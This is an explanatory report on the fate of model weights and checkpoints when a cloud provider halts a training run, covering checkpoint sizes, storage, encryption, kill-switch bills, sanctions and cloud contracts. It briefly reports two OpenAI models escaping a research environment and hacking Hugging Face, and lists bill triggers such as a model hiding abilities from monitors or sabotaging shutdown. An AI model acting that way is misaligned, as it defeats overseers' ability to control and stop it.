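# What happens to model weights and checkpoints when a cloud provider halts a training run

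## What does a cloud provider hold when a training run stops?

Most companies that train large AI models rent the computers they train on. The compute provider supplies the machines, network and storage, while the customer, the developer, supplies the code and data and runs the training. A halt is any stop the provider imposes before a run finishes, perhaps because of an unpaid bill, a court order or suspected misuse. The customer then loses access to the machines, but the unfinished model remains on equipment the provider controls, and someone has to decide whether to keep it, restrict access to it, return it or destroy it.

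Hardly anyone has written directly about that decision. The best evidence on the physical side comes from the engineering literature on crashed training runs and from cloud companies' manuals for switching machines off. Neither describes a halt against the customer's will, but it is fairly safe to infer that they apply to one, since it would use the same machines and mostly the same commands.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, say AI firms rent computing power because of economies of scale and the upfront cost of data centres, which house tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. They add that some AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. The question of who holds an unfinished model arises mainly when the provider and customer are separate firms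 with separate interests.

### How a run produces a model

A model consists of weights, which are numbers that determine what it does with an input. A large model can have trillions of them. A training run adjusts the weights over weeks or months by repeating a few steps, which *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The machines pass a batch of data through the model and measure its error. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Finally, software called the optimizer moves each weight a little. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion weights that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Each update used 67 million tokens, which works out to about 230,000 updates.

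A halt can fall between any two of these updates, and the weights at that point are already a model that somebody could run. It will tend to be worse than the finished model and will usually lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The optimizer needs a memory of its own. Adam, long the standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

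m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Adam then moves the weight in proportion to m/√v, so weights with noisy gradients take smaller steps. The averages m and v are the optimizer state. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, gives β₁ as 0.9 and β₂ as 0.95 where training uses a variant of Adam, so most of each average comes from the last ten or twenty updates. A developer doesn't need the optimizer state to use the model, but does need it to resume training without a disruption.

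A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one moment: the weights, the optimizer state, and small items such as the position in the training data. Developers save checkpoints because large clusters fail often. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training. Developers also use checkpoints to undo damage. DeepSeek rolled its runs back to earlier states when the error suddenly spiked. A provider that halts a run will therefore usually find several checkpoints from different points in training. The number depends on how often the customer deletes old ones.

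### How large the files are

Training software commonly computes with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so the weights of a one-trillion-weight model fill 2 TB. Very small updates can vanish at 16 bits, so the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy at four bytes per weight, and Adam's two averages take another four bytes each. A full checkpoint therefore takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB. This convention goes back at least to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, and Han and colleagues still use it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a 70-billion-weight model, or 12 bytes per weight, because it leaves out the 16-bit copy, which anyone can regenerate by rounding the master copy.

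*ZeRO* counts the master copy of the weights as part of the optimizer state, and training software may store it there too. A provider that erased the files labelled as weights but kept those labelled as optimizer state could still have the whole model, at higher precision than the version it erased.

The figures for Kimi K2 fit the convention. Its report gives about 6 TB of accelerator memory for the 2-byte weights plus a 4-byte buffer for accumulating gradients, close to the expected total for 1.04 trillion weights at six bytes each. The buffer is scratch space, and a checkpoint can leave it out. Current practice differs from the 14 bytes because of the optimizer. Kimi K2 was trained with a version of Muon, a newer optimizer, and DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most of its weights. Muon keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two, which lowers the total to about 10 bytes per weight.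 The memory budget in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training on a single eight-accelerator machine, also counts one average per weight for Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) avoids Adam for some very large lookup tables because Adam's optimizer state takes too much memory.

Low-precision training does not shrink the checkpoint much by default. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, describe NVIDIA software that can hold the working weights in 8-bit or 4-bit form, which reduces working memory and network traffic. By default, the master copy and the optimizer state stay at 32 bits, and the software converts the low-precision weights back to 16 bits when it saves them. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the checkpoint itself, shrinking the model part sixteenfold and the optimizer part twofold. That would bring 14 TB down to roughly 6 TB if the master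 copy counts with the optimizer. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests optimizer states at 8 and even 4 bits, but only on models of 60 to 350 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the ones at issue. For a large run in late 2026, 10 to 14 TB per trillion weights still looks like the right planning figure.

The weights needed to run a model take up far less space than a full training checkpoint, and the space they need is shrinking. Kimi (2026), announcing the 2.8-trillion-weight successor K3, says it was trained to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. At half a byte each, those weights come to about 1.4 TB plus some scaling factors, while a full training checkpoint at 10 bytes per weight would come to 28 TB. A thief, or a customer who wants to retrieve the model quickly, therefore needs only about a twentieth of the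 data. Even the full checkpoint of the trillion-weight example would fit on the local disks of a single machine with room to spare. One configuration from Nebius, a cloud company specialising in AI hardware, has six disks of 3.84 TB each.

### Where the files sit, and what survives

During a run, the live model is split across the machines in the cluster. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-weight model on 12,288 accelerators, four to a machine, so more than 3,000 machines each held a part. Some of the state may be in the machines' ordinary memory. In the FlashNext-RL setup, the master copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state are kept there, and the accelerators fetch what they need.

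*DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a system in which each accelerator's share of the checkpoint, 10 to 15 GB, goes first to a buffer in ordinary memory and then to a file system shared by all the machines. Each share is a separate file, or shard. In the NVIDIA software, each shard also includes its position within the full weights, so that a cluster with a different layout can load the set. Anyone who wants to keep a checkpoint has to keep all of its shards from the same point in training.

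Whether a copy survives a halt depends on where it is stored. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes between disks inside the rented machine and disks or storage services that the machine reaches over a network. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, data on the internal disks survives a reboot, but AWS cryptographically erases every block if anyone stops, hibernates or terminates the machine. Nebius customers also lose local data when a machine stops. Google Cloud lists several more ways to lose it, including when a machine is forced to stop, when Google reclaims a discounted "Spot" machine, and when billing is disabled for the project. Google has an option, still in preview, that keeps local data through a stop, but the customer has to choose it.

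According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, each network disk has a setting that determines whether it is deleted when its machine is terminated. By default, AWS keeps a data disk that the customer attached at launch through the web console, but deletes one attached at launch through the command line. Object storage (a service that keeps files independently of any machine) and shared file systems are not deleted when a machine is terminated.

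| Location | What is likely to be there | After a reboot | After the machine stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Live weights and gradients, often optimizer state | Gone | Gone |
| Ordinary memory | Offloaded optimizer state, checkpoints on their way to storage | Gone | Gone |
| Disks inside the machine | Recent checkpoint copies, cached data | Survives | Gone, unless the customer has chosen otherwise where the provider allows it |
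| Network disks | Code, logs, some checkpoints | Survives | Depends on a setting |
| Shared file system or object storage | The main series of checkpoints | Survives | Survives until someone deletes it or the account lapses |

A provider that wants the most recent state therefore has to save it before stopping the machines, and its standard tools may not help. Google Cloud's local disks do not support snapshots, the usual way of copying a disk from outside the machine. The documented method is to attach a second disk and copy the files from within the machine, which requires a login that normally belongs to the customer.

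### Abrupt and warned stops

When a provider stops a run abruptly, the run loses access to its machines. It also loses every update since the last complete checkpoint, along with the money spent computing those updates. A save in progress may leave only some of the checkpoint's shards, and the run can't resume from a partial set.

Newer checkpointing systems make abrupt stops somewhat worse for custody. Because writing 14 TB to remote storage is slow, they save small, frequent updates to fast memory and full copies to remote storage less often. TierCheck, for example, keeps updates in a machine's own memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack, and it relies on the remote copy only when a whole rack fails. Han and colleagues chose that design because rack failures are rare. But a halt resembles every rack failing at once, so the updates in memory are lost and only the older copy in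 remote storage remains.

When a stop comes with a warning, the job receives a signal and some time to write a last checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Best Practices* for Run:ai, its software for sharing a cluster among competing jobs, gives a default of 30 seconds, which the operator can extend to five minutes. It tells users to save to shared network storage because a file on a local disk may be lost. Whether the time is long enough depends on the storage. Writing 14 TB in 30 seconds requires about 470 GB per second, and writing it in five minutes requires about 47 GB per second. Split across 3,000 machines, the 14 TB is under 5 GB each, so the shared storage is more likely to be the bottleneck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a simple blocking save of a 70-billion-weight model takes 30 to 60 seconds, which is at or past the default. Saving in shards, with each accelerator writing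 its own part, takes 5 to 10 seconds.

Customers also do not always get a warning. AWS tries to shut a machine down cleanly but does not promise that the customer's shutdown scripts will run. Some of the physical machines it rents without a virtualisation layer do not support cooperative shutdown.

The grace period that lets a developer save a final checkpoint also gives a dishonest developer time to delete the whole series of checkpoints or destroy the encryption keys. If the provider halts the run because it suspects wrongdoing, it can block deletion on the shared storage before sending the warning, but this doesn't stop the customer from destroying keys kept elsewhere.

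### Who can read the files

A provider can have custody of the files, meaning physical or technical control, without being able to read them. Large providers routinely encrypt stored data ("encryption at rest"), scrambling it when they write it to disk and unscrambling it when they read it back. This protects the data if someone steals a drive. Because the provider holds the key, this encryption doesn't prevent it from reading the data, although contracts and internal access rules may.

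Customers who want more protection can take control of the encryption key, but the product names can be misleading. A "customer-managed" key typically sits in the provider's own key service, where the customer sets the permissions. A key is strictly customer-held only if the provider does not have it, for instance because the customer encrypts each checkpoint before uploading it. Google Cloud's local disks accept neither customer-managed nor customer-supplied keys, so a copy stored there has only Google's encryption unless the customer's own software also encrypts it.

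Encryption at rest also doesn't protect weights once they are loaded from disk into memory. Accelerators need readable weights to compute, so on an ordinary rented machine, a provider that controls the underlying system could in principle read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that shields memory from the machine's owner during computation and can prove to the customer which software is running.

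| Arrangement | Can the provider read the model? | Can it copy the model? | Can it destroy the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key | Yes, technically | Yes, in usable form | Yes, by deleting the files or the key |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's key service | While the customer's permission stands | Yes, but the copy depends on the same key | Yes, by deleting the files |
| Customer-held key | Not from storage, though possibly from memory during the run | Encrypted copies only | Yes, by deleting the files |
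| Customer-held key with confidential computing | No | Encrypted copies only | Yes, by deleting the files |

The last column is the same in every row because a provider can always destroy what it stores. A customer who holds the encryption key can destroy it too, from anywhere, by cryptographic erasure, which means destroying every copy of the key so that the files can't be decrypted. A provider could therefore keep 14 TB under guard for a year and then learn that nobody can open it. During the run, a readable copy of the model exists in the memory of the provider's machines. That memory clears when the machines stop, and if the key was only ever held there and by the customer, the provider can no longer read the stored files.

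Even without encryption, a provider has a limited view of a training run. Heim and colleagues find that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate how much computation it has used. These records do not show which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Checking that would require direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, confidential computing might let customers prove such details without exposing the rest. For now, when a run stops, a provider may well know that it holds a very large model but not which directory contains the latest good copy.

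### Four choices, and what happens if nobody makes one

The provider, or whoever instructs it, can do four things with the files. It can preserve them as evidence, keeping an unaltered and documented copy for an investigator or a court. It can freeze them, so that nobody may use, copy or change them until someone decides what to do with them. It can let the customer download them, which over a 10-gigabit line would take about three hours for the 14 TB checkpoint and under half an hour for the weights alone. Or it can delete them, which has to include the master copy, any duplicates on local and network disks, and the earlier checkpoints.

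A provider can combine some of these options. Because files copy perfectly, it can give the customer one copy and keep another as evidence. Handing the files back removes nothing from the provider's storage unless the provider then deletes its own copy. To freeze the files, the provider has to shut out the customer's accounts and its own staff, and switch off any automatic clean-up rules that the customer set up to discard old checkpoints.

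If no one acts to preserve them, the weights and checkpoints are deleted in stages. Data in memory and on local disks is lost as soon as the machines stop. If the provider halts a run by cutting off billing, Google Cloud's list suggests that this step alone would erase the local disks. Whether network disks are kept or deleted depends on a flag set or left unset when the run began. Checkpoints in shared storage last longest, but they continue to cost money, and a customer who has just lost access to the service has little reason to keep paying. Once the payments stop, the deletion periods in the contract determine how long the last copies remain.

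## Who can make a provider halt a run, and do their powers cover the weights?

The reason for a halt affects what should happen to the files. A late payment doesn't make a customer dangerous, and the dispute will probably end with the customer getting its checkpoints back. If the provider halted the run because the customer was training a model to write malware, returning the files could be the worst option.

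### Why a provider stops a run

The commercial reasons for halting a run are non-payment and breach of terms, and in both cases the provider decides by itself. In a payment dispute, the provider has no objection to the model, and the checkpoints matter to it as a storage cost and perhaps as leverage. If a breach concerns what the customer is training, the checkpoints are probably both the best evidence of the breach and what the provider wants to keep out of use.

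A provider must halt a run if a regulator or court orders it to. Sanctions and export controls can also require a halt, even if no official knows the run exists. Once the government has listed the customer, the provider has to work out for itself that it can no longer serve that customer, and what it may do with the customer's property.

A security emergency may begin with the theft of the customer's passwords or with the model itself. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed that July, in which two of its models escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A provider that saw an attack like that coming from its own machines would be unlikely to wait for a court order before stopping it.

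Providers also cut customers off by mistake. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a field blank when they set it up. UniSuper recovered from backups. The same kind of mistake could happen to a developer training a model, who may not have a second copy of a 14 TB checkpoint.

These causes can be hard to tell apart at first. An automated abuse alarm might mean a real breach, a stolen account or a false positive, and the provider may have to stop the run before it knows which. How it should handle the files depends heavily on the cause. After a false alarm, the customer should get everything back at once, but after an account theft, the provider first has to make sure it isn't giving the model to the thief.

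### The provider as enforcer

Heim and colleagues make the most developed case for having providers stop runs on a regulator's behalf. They propose four roles for the provider. As a securer, it protects the model and the customer's other secrets from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that they use the machines as they have reported. As an enforcer, it limits or removes access for customers who break the rules.

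The enforcement actions they list run from mild to severe. A provider could refuse to supply computing power above some threshold until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained approval. It could also slow a job, reduce the number of machines, switch the job off, fine the customer, or shut the customer out entirely and report it to the authorities. They also want providers to write rules on AI development into their terms of service, which a provider can enforce without a regulator.

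They rate shutting out an account as highly feasible, and providers already do it widely. They think a provider can't currently act against one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider told to stop "the model" may well therefore stop everything the customer runs and block access to files unrelated to the problem.

Heim and colleagues do not think the US government had the legal power to make this work in 2024. The rules then in place or under discussion would have let it make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but not foreign customers whose models might be misused later, or any American customers. President Trump has since revoked the executive order on AI that the paper used as its case study. Heim and colleagues call for new authority to halt runs, with a process for appeals and corrective action. They suggest halting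 a run when it exceeds the computing power its approval allows, or when the developer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties who need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

The paper treats weights as something to protect from thieves, and the records it proposes that providers keep for investigators cover use, such as accelerator hours and customer identities. It has no rule for stored models, including who keeps the checkpoints after a halt, for how long, and whether the provider may return or delete them. This omission is significant given the rest of the proposal, because an appeal does little for a customer if the provider has deleted the model by the time the customer wins. The provider's roles as securer and enforcer also conflict when enforcement targets a customer whose secrets the provider is protecting.

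### Bills that would create a power to stop a model

California came closest to legally requiring cloud providers to be able to halt a training run. Its bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to promptly shut down any resources those customers were using to train or run models. The shutdown requirement applied to the machines, and the bill had no similar rule for the files left on them.

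The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) proposed a permit-based bill to Congress, with independent audits, hardware monitoring and "emergency powers". The advocacy group's summary does not specify who would hold those powers, and it does not mention weights.

Three federal texts followed in the summer of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put their names to a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917.

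| Text | Whom it binds | Who could order a stop | Rule on weights after a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of very large models, and operators of large clusters | A court, if the state attorney general sued | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $50 million in revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Its contents list has no section on emergency orders | Its contents list has only a report on weight security | Discussion draft |
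| FRONTIER Act | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, such a model, and anyone who knowingly acts with them | Secretary of Commerce | None in the section on emergency orders | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that sell access to very large models and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Secretary of Homeland Security | Preserve weights and telemetry | Introduced in the House |

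The Kill Switch Act is the only one of the four with an explicit instruction about weights. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to cut off users or shut the model down. Covered incidents include a model hiding its abilities from monitors, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The company would then have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (operating records) and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials could check by on-site inspection or forensic review. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, and a request for reconsideration would not pause the order.

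The preservation requirement has no set duration and no procedure for ending it. It also does not mention checkpoints or optimizer state, so a company could arguably comply by keeping the latest weights and discarding every file that shows how the model reached that state.

The bill would also mostly not cover a halted training run. It never mentions training runs, and its definitions would exclude a developer with nothing yet on the market, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the duty as one on developers of the most powerful systems. A cloud company that hosts finished models and earns enough from them might be covered for those models, but not for training runs it hosts for others. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule every year, so this could change. If a covered company keeps its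 weights on rented storage, the bill requires that company to preserve them but puts no matching duty on the provider that controls the disks.

The FRONTIER Act fits a halted run much better. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing attacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and acts with the developer in the suspended work. A provider that knew of the order and kept the machines running would therefore risk penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and an individual who wilfully broke the order could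 face up to ten years in prison.

The Act probably applies to a run that stops before the model is finished, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has initiated the training of a frontier model. A developer could dispute this, though. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which takes tens of thousands of accelerators weeks or months, and a run that stops early may not have reached that threshold.

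The bigger gap is that the Act lists storing a model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, but not among those the Secretary may suspend. Section 8 also has no rule on keeping, seizing or deleting weights. A provider that only keeps or deletes the files is probably not taking part in "development".

The Secretary might still be able to influence custody of the weights indirectly. A restriction can depend on whether specified security measures are in place, so an order could, for example, permit limited work only while the weights stay in an approved facility. An order would also apply to any model made by modifying the weights, whether by further training, compression or merging with another model. It would bind the developer's "successors and assigns" too, so a buyer could not take over the checkpoint and carry on.

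A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lapses after 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on fresh findings. These limits are hard to reconcile with section 8's lack of any requirement to keep the checkpoints, because a developer can resume work when an order lapses only if somebody has kept them.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, defines an AI model as the set of weights that turns inputs into outputs, so a power over "the model" would plainly have covered the weights. The FRONTIER Act instead takes its definition from a 2020 statute, so whether an order to suspend a model applies to the stored files depends more on how the Secretary words the order.

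None of these bills was close to becoming law by late 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and its Science, Space, and Technology committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September and for added language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy had a separate kill switch proposal, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI bills. By 27 November, Trahan and Obernolte had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, but Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reported that there was still no consensus bill. The July wording may therefore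 change, and Congress could still add a rule on weights.

### Sanctions and export rules

Sanctions law already has rules for holding a blocked customer's property, although they weren't written with models in mind. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency and block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting programmes. When OFAC puts a customer on its list of blocked persons, the customer still owns its property, but an American provider may not transfer, export or otherwise deal in it without a licence. The provider must report the blocked property it holds within ten business days, and again every year. The same rules apply to a company if blocked persons own half or more of it.

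OFAC's regulations define property to include intangible property and contracts of any kind. They don't name model weights, but very likely cover them. If so, handing the checkpoints back would be illegal without a licence. Deleting them probably would be too, because the regulations treat any act that alters or surrenders an interest in property as a transfer. The provider would have to freeze the files.

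The provider might also have to pay for the storage. For blocked tangible property, such as a ship, OFAC's programmes typically make the owner responsible for upkeep but forbid paying for it out of blocked funds. They also let OFAC have blocked property sold and the proceeds held in a blocked account. Files probably don't count as tangible property, and a provider could end up storing a sanctioned customer's model for years without being able to collect payment.

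The emergency powers statute exempts "information or informational materials", such as publications and films, from this kind of control, and a customer could argue that weights qualify. But OFAC's regulations withhold the exemption from dealings in material that was not fully created at the time of the transaction, which describes a half-trained model fairly well. The argument seems stronger for a finished model that the developer has already published.

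Export rules mostly govern transfers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to send certain software and technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule controlling the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

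The general rules remain, and they probably cover unpublished weights that count as American technology or software. Whether a provider needs a licence to return those weights depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The clearest problem is returning a checkpoint to a company on the Entity List. BIS also warned in May 2025 that providers may need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company based in China or certain other countries. A provider that learns this partway through a run has a strong reason to halt it.

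One of the general prohibitions restricts more than the movement of items. Someone who knows of a violation involving an item that has left the country, or is about to, may not sell, transfer, store, use or dispose of that item, among other things. Applied literally to a checkpoint, this would forbid the provider from either keeping or deleting it. The practical solution is to report the violation to BIS and ask for permission to keep or delete the checkpoint.

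Under the same rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the technology stays encrypted from end to end to a sufficient standard and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A provider could therefore move a checkpoint it cannot read to a foreign data centre without a licence, but giving somebody the decryption key can require the same licence as giving them the model.

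### The June 2026 order and OpenAI's August pause

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access for a time to two new models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were already finished. The order is weak evidence about custody of weights, because blocking access does not require anyone to move, surrender or delete them. It does suggest that the executive branch can act against a specific model without waiting for Congress to pass a kill switch law.

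Politico describes the White House's restrictions on new models that summer as abrupt and links them to security concerns about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Other governments noticed the restrictions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report that Politico cites. A foreign developer that trains on American machines has a similar worry but more to lose, because the provider may hold the only copy of the developer's model.

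The FRONTIER Act would narrow this route by making section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other order based substantially on that ground. Whether a developer could have stopped the June order this way depends on the reasons the government gave for it. The Act would not affect an ordinary sanctions listing or a debt.

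OpenAI's pause of its own training in August 2026 was simpler because the company made the decision itself and kept custody of the model. It could choose which checkpoints to keep and when to resume. No provider had to judge whether returning the files was safe, and no outside authority needed power over them. A customer whose provider imposes the halt can make those choices only if the contract or a court allows it.

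## What do cloud contracts promise about a customer's data?

After a halt, a customer will usually look first to its contract for a right to get its checkpoints back. Most customers accept a provider's standard terms when they open an account, while the largest developers negotiate their own. The clauses on stored data apply to checkpoints as they do to any other file.

### The AWS Customer Agreement

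The AWS Customer Agreement, last revised on 1 June (AWS, 2026), is a good guide to what a customer without much bargaining power can expect. It defines "Your Content" as whatever the customer transfers to AWS for storage or processing, plus "any computational results" the customer derives from it. A checkpoint is a computational result, so the definition almost certainly covers it. AWS gets no rights in the content except to use it to provide the service. These terms settle ownership only between AWS and the customer, and other people may still have claims to the content.

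Section 4.1 lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice on several grounds:

- The customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability.
- The customer is in material breach of the agreement.
- The customer hasn't paid.
- The customer has stopped trading normally or entered bankruptcy.

AWS only has to "reasonably determine" that one of these grounds applies. The liability ground is especially broad, and a credible copyright complaint about the training data might satisfy it. An email counts as notice from the moment AWS sends it, whether or not the customer receives it.

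Section 4.2, on the effects of suspension, provides only that the customer owes whatever fees AWS bills for the period and gets no service credits. It doesn't specify whether AWS will keep the stored content, or for how long. Because the contract continues, so do AWS's general duties, including one to take reasonable measures to help the customer secure its content against accidental or unlawful loss. The customer is supposed to be able to end a suspension by fixing the problem, which suggests that AWS isn't allowed to delete everything in the meantime, but this is an inference from how the clauses fit together, not an explicit promise. The agreement also makes the customer responsible for its own backups, which it can't make once AWS has locked it out.

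Under section 5.2(a), AWS can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Under section 5.2(b), it can end the contract immediately if the problem that led to a suspension can't be remedied, or if the customer hasn't remedied it within 30 days. It can also do so if its relationship with a technology supplier changes, or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities".

AWS could cut off a customer because a government agency asked it to, and still refuse to show the agency the customer's model. Under section 1.4, AWS will give a customer's content to a government only if the law or a binding order makes that necessary.

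The main protection for stored data is in section 5.3(b). AWS promises that for 30 days after termination it will not remove the customer's content "as a result of the termination" and will let the customer retrieve it. But the customer can retrieve its content only if it has paid everything it owes. Section 3.1 rules out withholding or offsetting payments, so a customer that disputes its bill may have to pay in full to get its model back. More importantly, neither promise applies if AWS terminated under section 5.2(b), even if the customer was not at fault. A customer cut off because a software supplier withdrew a licence loses this protection, just as one that committed fraud does.

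The agreement also sets no date by which AWS must erase the content. Once the promise lapses, AWS may delete the checkpoints or keep them. AWS's help pages have long described a 90-day period in which a customer can reopen a closed account, so its practice is probably more lenient than its contract. A customer that needs the files on day 40 would be relying on that practice.

If AWS deletes a model, section 9.1 excludes liability for "the value of your content", as well as for lost profits and for the service being unavailable. Section 9.2 caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. For a large training run the cap could be hundreds of millions of dollars, but section 9.1 already excludes the most important loss, the value of the model. For accounts in the EU, neither the exclusion nor the cap applies to gross negligence or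 wilful misconduct. If AWS deliberately destroyed checkpoints in breach of contract, a European developer might therefore have a claim where an American developer would struggle.

A customer could try to stop the deletion. American customers must arbitrate most disputes, and must first send a letter describing the claim. An arbitrator can order AWS to keep the files, but finding and appointing one could easily use up most of the 30 days. The Brazilian and Mexican versions of the agreement expressly let courts take protective measures until there is a tribunal. The American version has no such clause, although courts can sometimes step in.

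### One run, three halts

Suppose a developer is three months into a training run on AWS and has a series of 14 TB checkpoints in object storage. Day 0 is the day AWS halts the run.

| | Unpaid bill | AWS's own choice, with notice | Government request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | AWS suspends the account and the run stops | AWS gives 30 days' notice and the run continues | AWS terminates the contract and the run stops |
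| Day 30 | AWS may terminate immediately | The contract ends, the run stops and the 30-day retrieval period begins | No further step |
| Day 60 | No further step | The retrieval period ends | No further step |
| Last day the customer can count on access | Day 0 | Day 60, if it has paid | Day 0 |
| Day the checkpoint loses protection | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 0 |

In the non-payment case, the customer has until day 30 to pay and ask AWS to lift the suspension. Until then, the checkpoint is protected only indirectly, because the contract is still in force. If AWS terminates on day 30, paying the bill on day 31 no longer gives the customer a right to the files. AWS might still hand them over, since it would have been paid and would have no reason to keep them.

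Termination by AWS's own choice is by far the best of the three for the customer, who can keep training for a month, save a final checkpoint at a convenient moment, and download everything. The download takes hours at the speeds worked out earlier, so having any access at all matters much more to the customer than having a second month of it.

The government case is the worst because it is the fastest and because a hurried government request is quite likely to be reversed later. If AWS deleted the model on day 2 and the customer got the request withdrawn on day 20, the customer would have no grounds for complaint under the contract. Other law may still protect the files. For instance, if the request comes with a sanctions listing, AWS probably has to freeze them.

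The checkpoint also reaches day 0 if a breach can't be remedied. The agreement doesn't define such a breach, and it isn't obvious how the idea applies to training. A customer caught training a model to write malware might argue that stopping and deleting the model would be a remedy, but AWS could reply that it couldn't check for other copies.

### Google Cloud, Microsoft and CoreWeave

Google Cloud's October 2025 terms (Google Cloud, 2025) are more lenient about suspension. If a customer breaks the acceptable use policy, Google asks it to correct the violation and can suspend it after 24 hours. Google can suspend the customer immediately if it needs to protect its services or other customers or comply with the law, if it suspects that an outsider has accessed the account, or if the customer has broken one of a list of restrictions that includes export controls. Google promises to lift an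 immediate suspension once its cause is resolved and, if the customer asks, to explain the basis for it unless the law forbids that. The AWS agreement contains neither commitment. Google can also suspend a customer for late payment. The late-payment clause doesn't repeat the two commitments, but an amount that the customer disputed in good faith before the due date doesn't count as late.

Google has since tightened these terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts, recorded in September 2026 that Google can now suspend a customer that pays by a slow method such as bank transfer before any bill is late, if it reasonably thinks there is a risk of non-payment. Google can also terminate immediately for a material breach that it reasonably believes cannot be fixed, whereas customers previously always had 30 days to fix a breach. In October, ConductAtlas found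 that Google had extended its list of restrictions to cover customers' use of AI agents. Breaking a restriction is a ground for immediate suspension, so a developer that lets agents manage its training jobs could now also be suspended without warning over how it uses them.

Google's position on data during a suspension is clearer than AWS's. Its data processing addendum counts any period of suspension as part of the contract's term. Google's standing instruction to delete customer data takes effect at the end of the term, so a suspension alone doesn't begin the deletion process. After the term ends, Google allows a recovery period of up to 30 days and then has to delete the data within 180 days.

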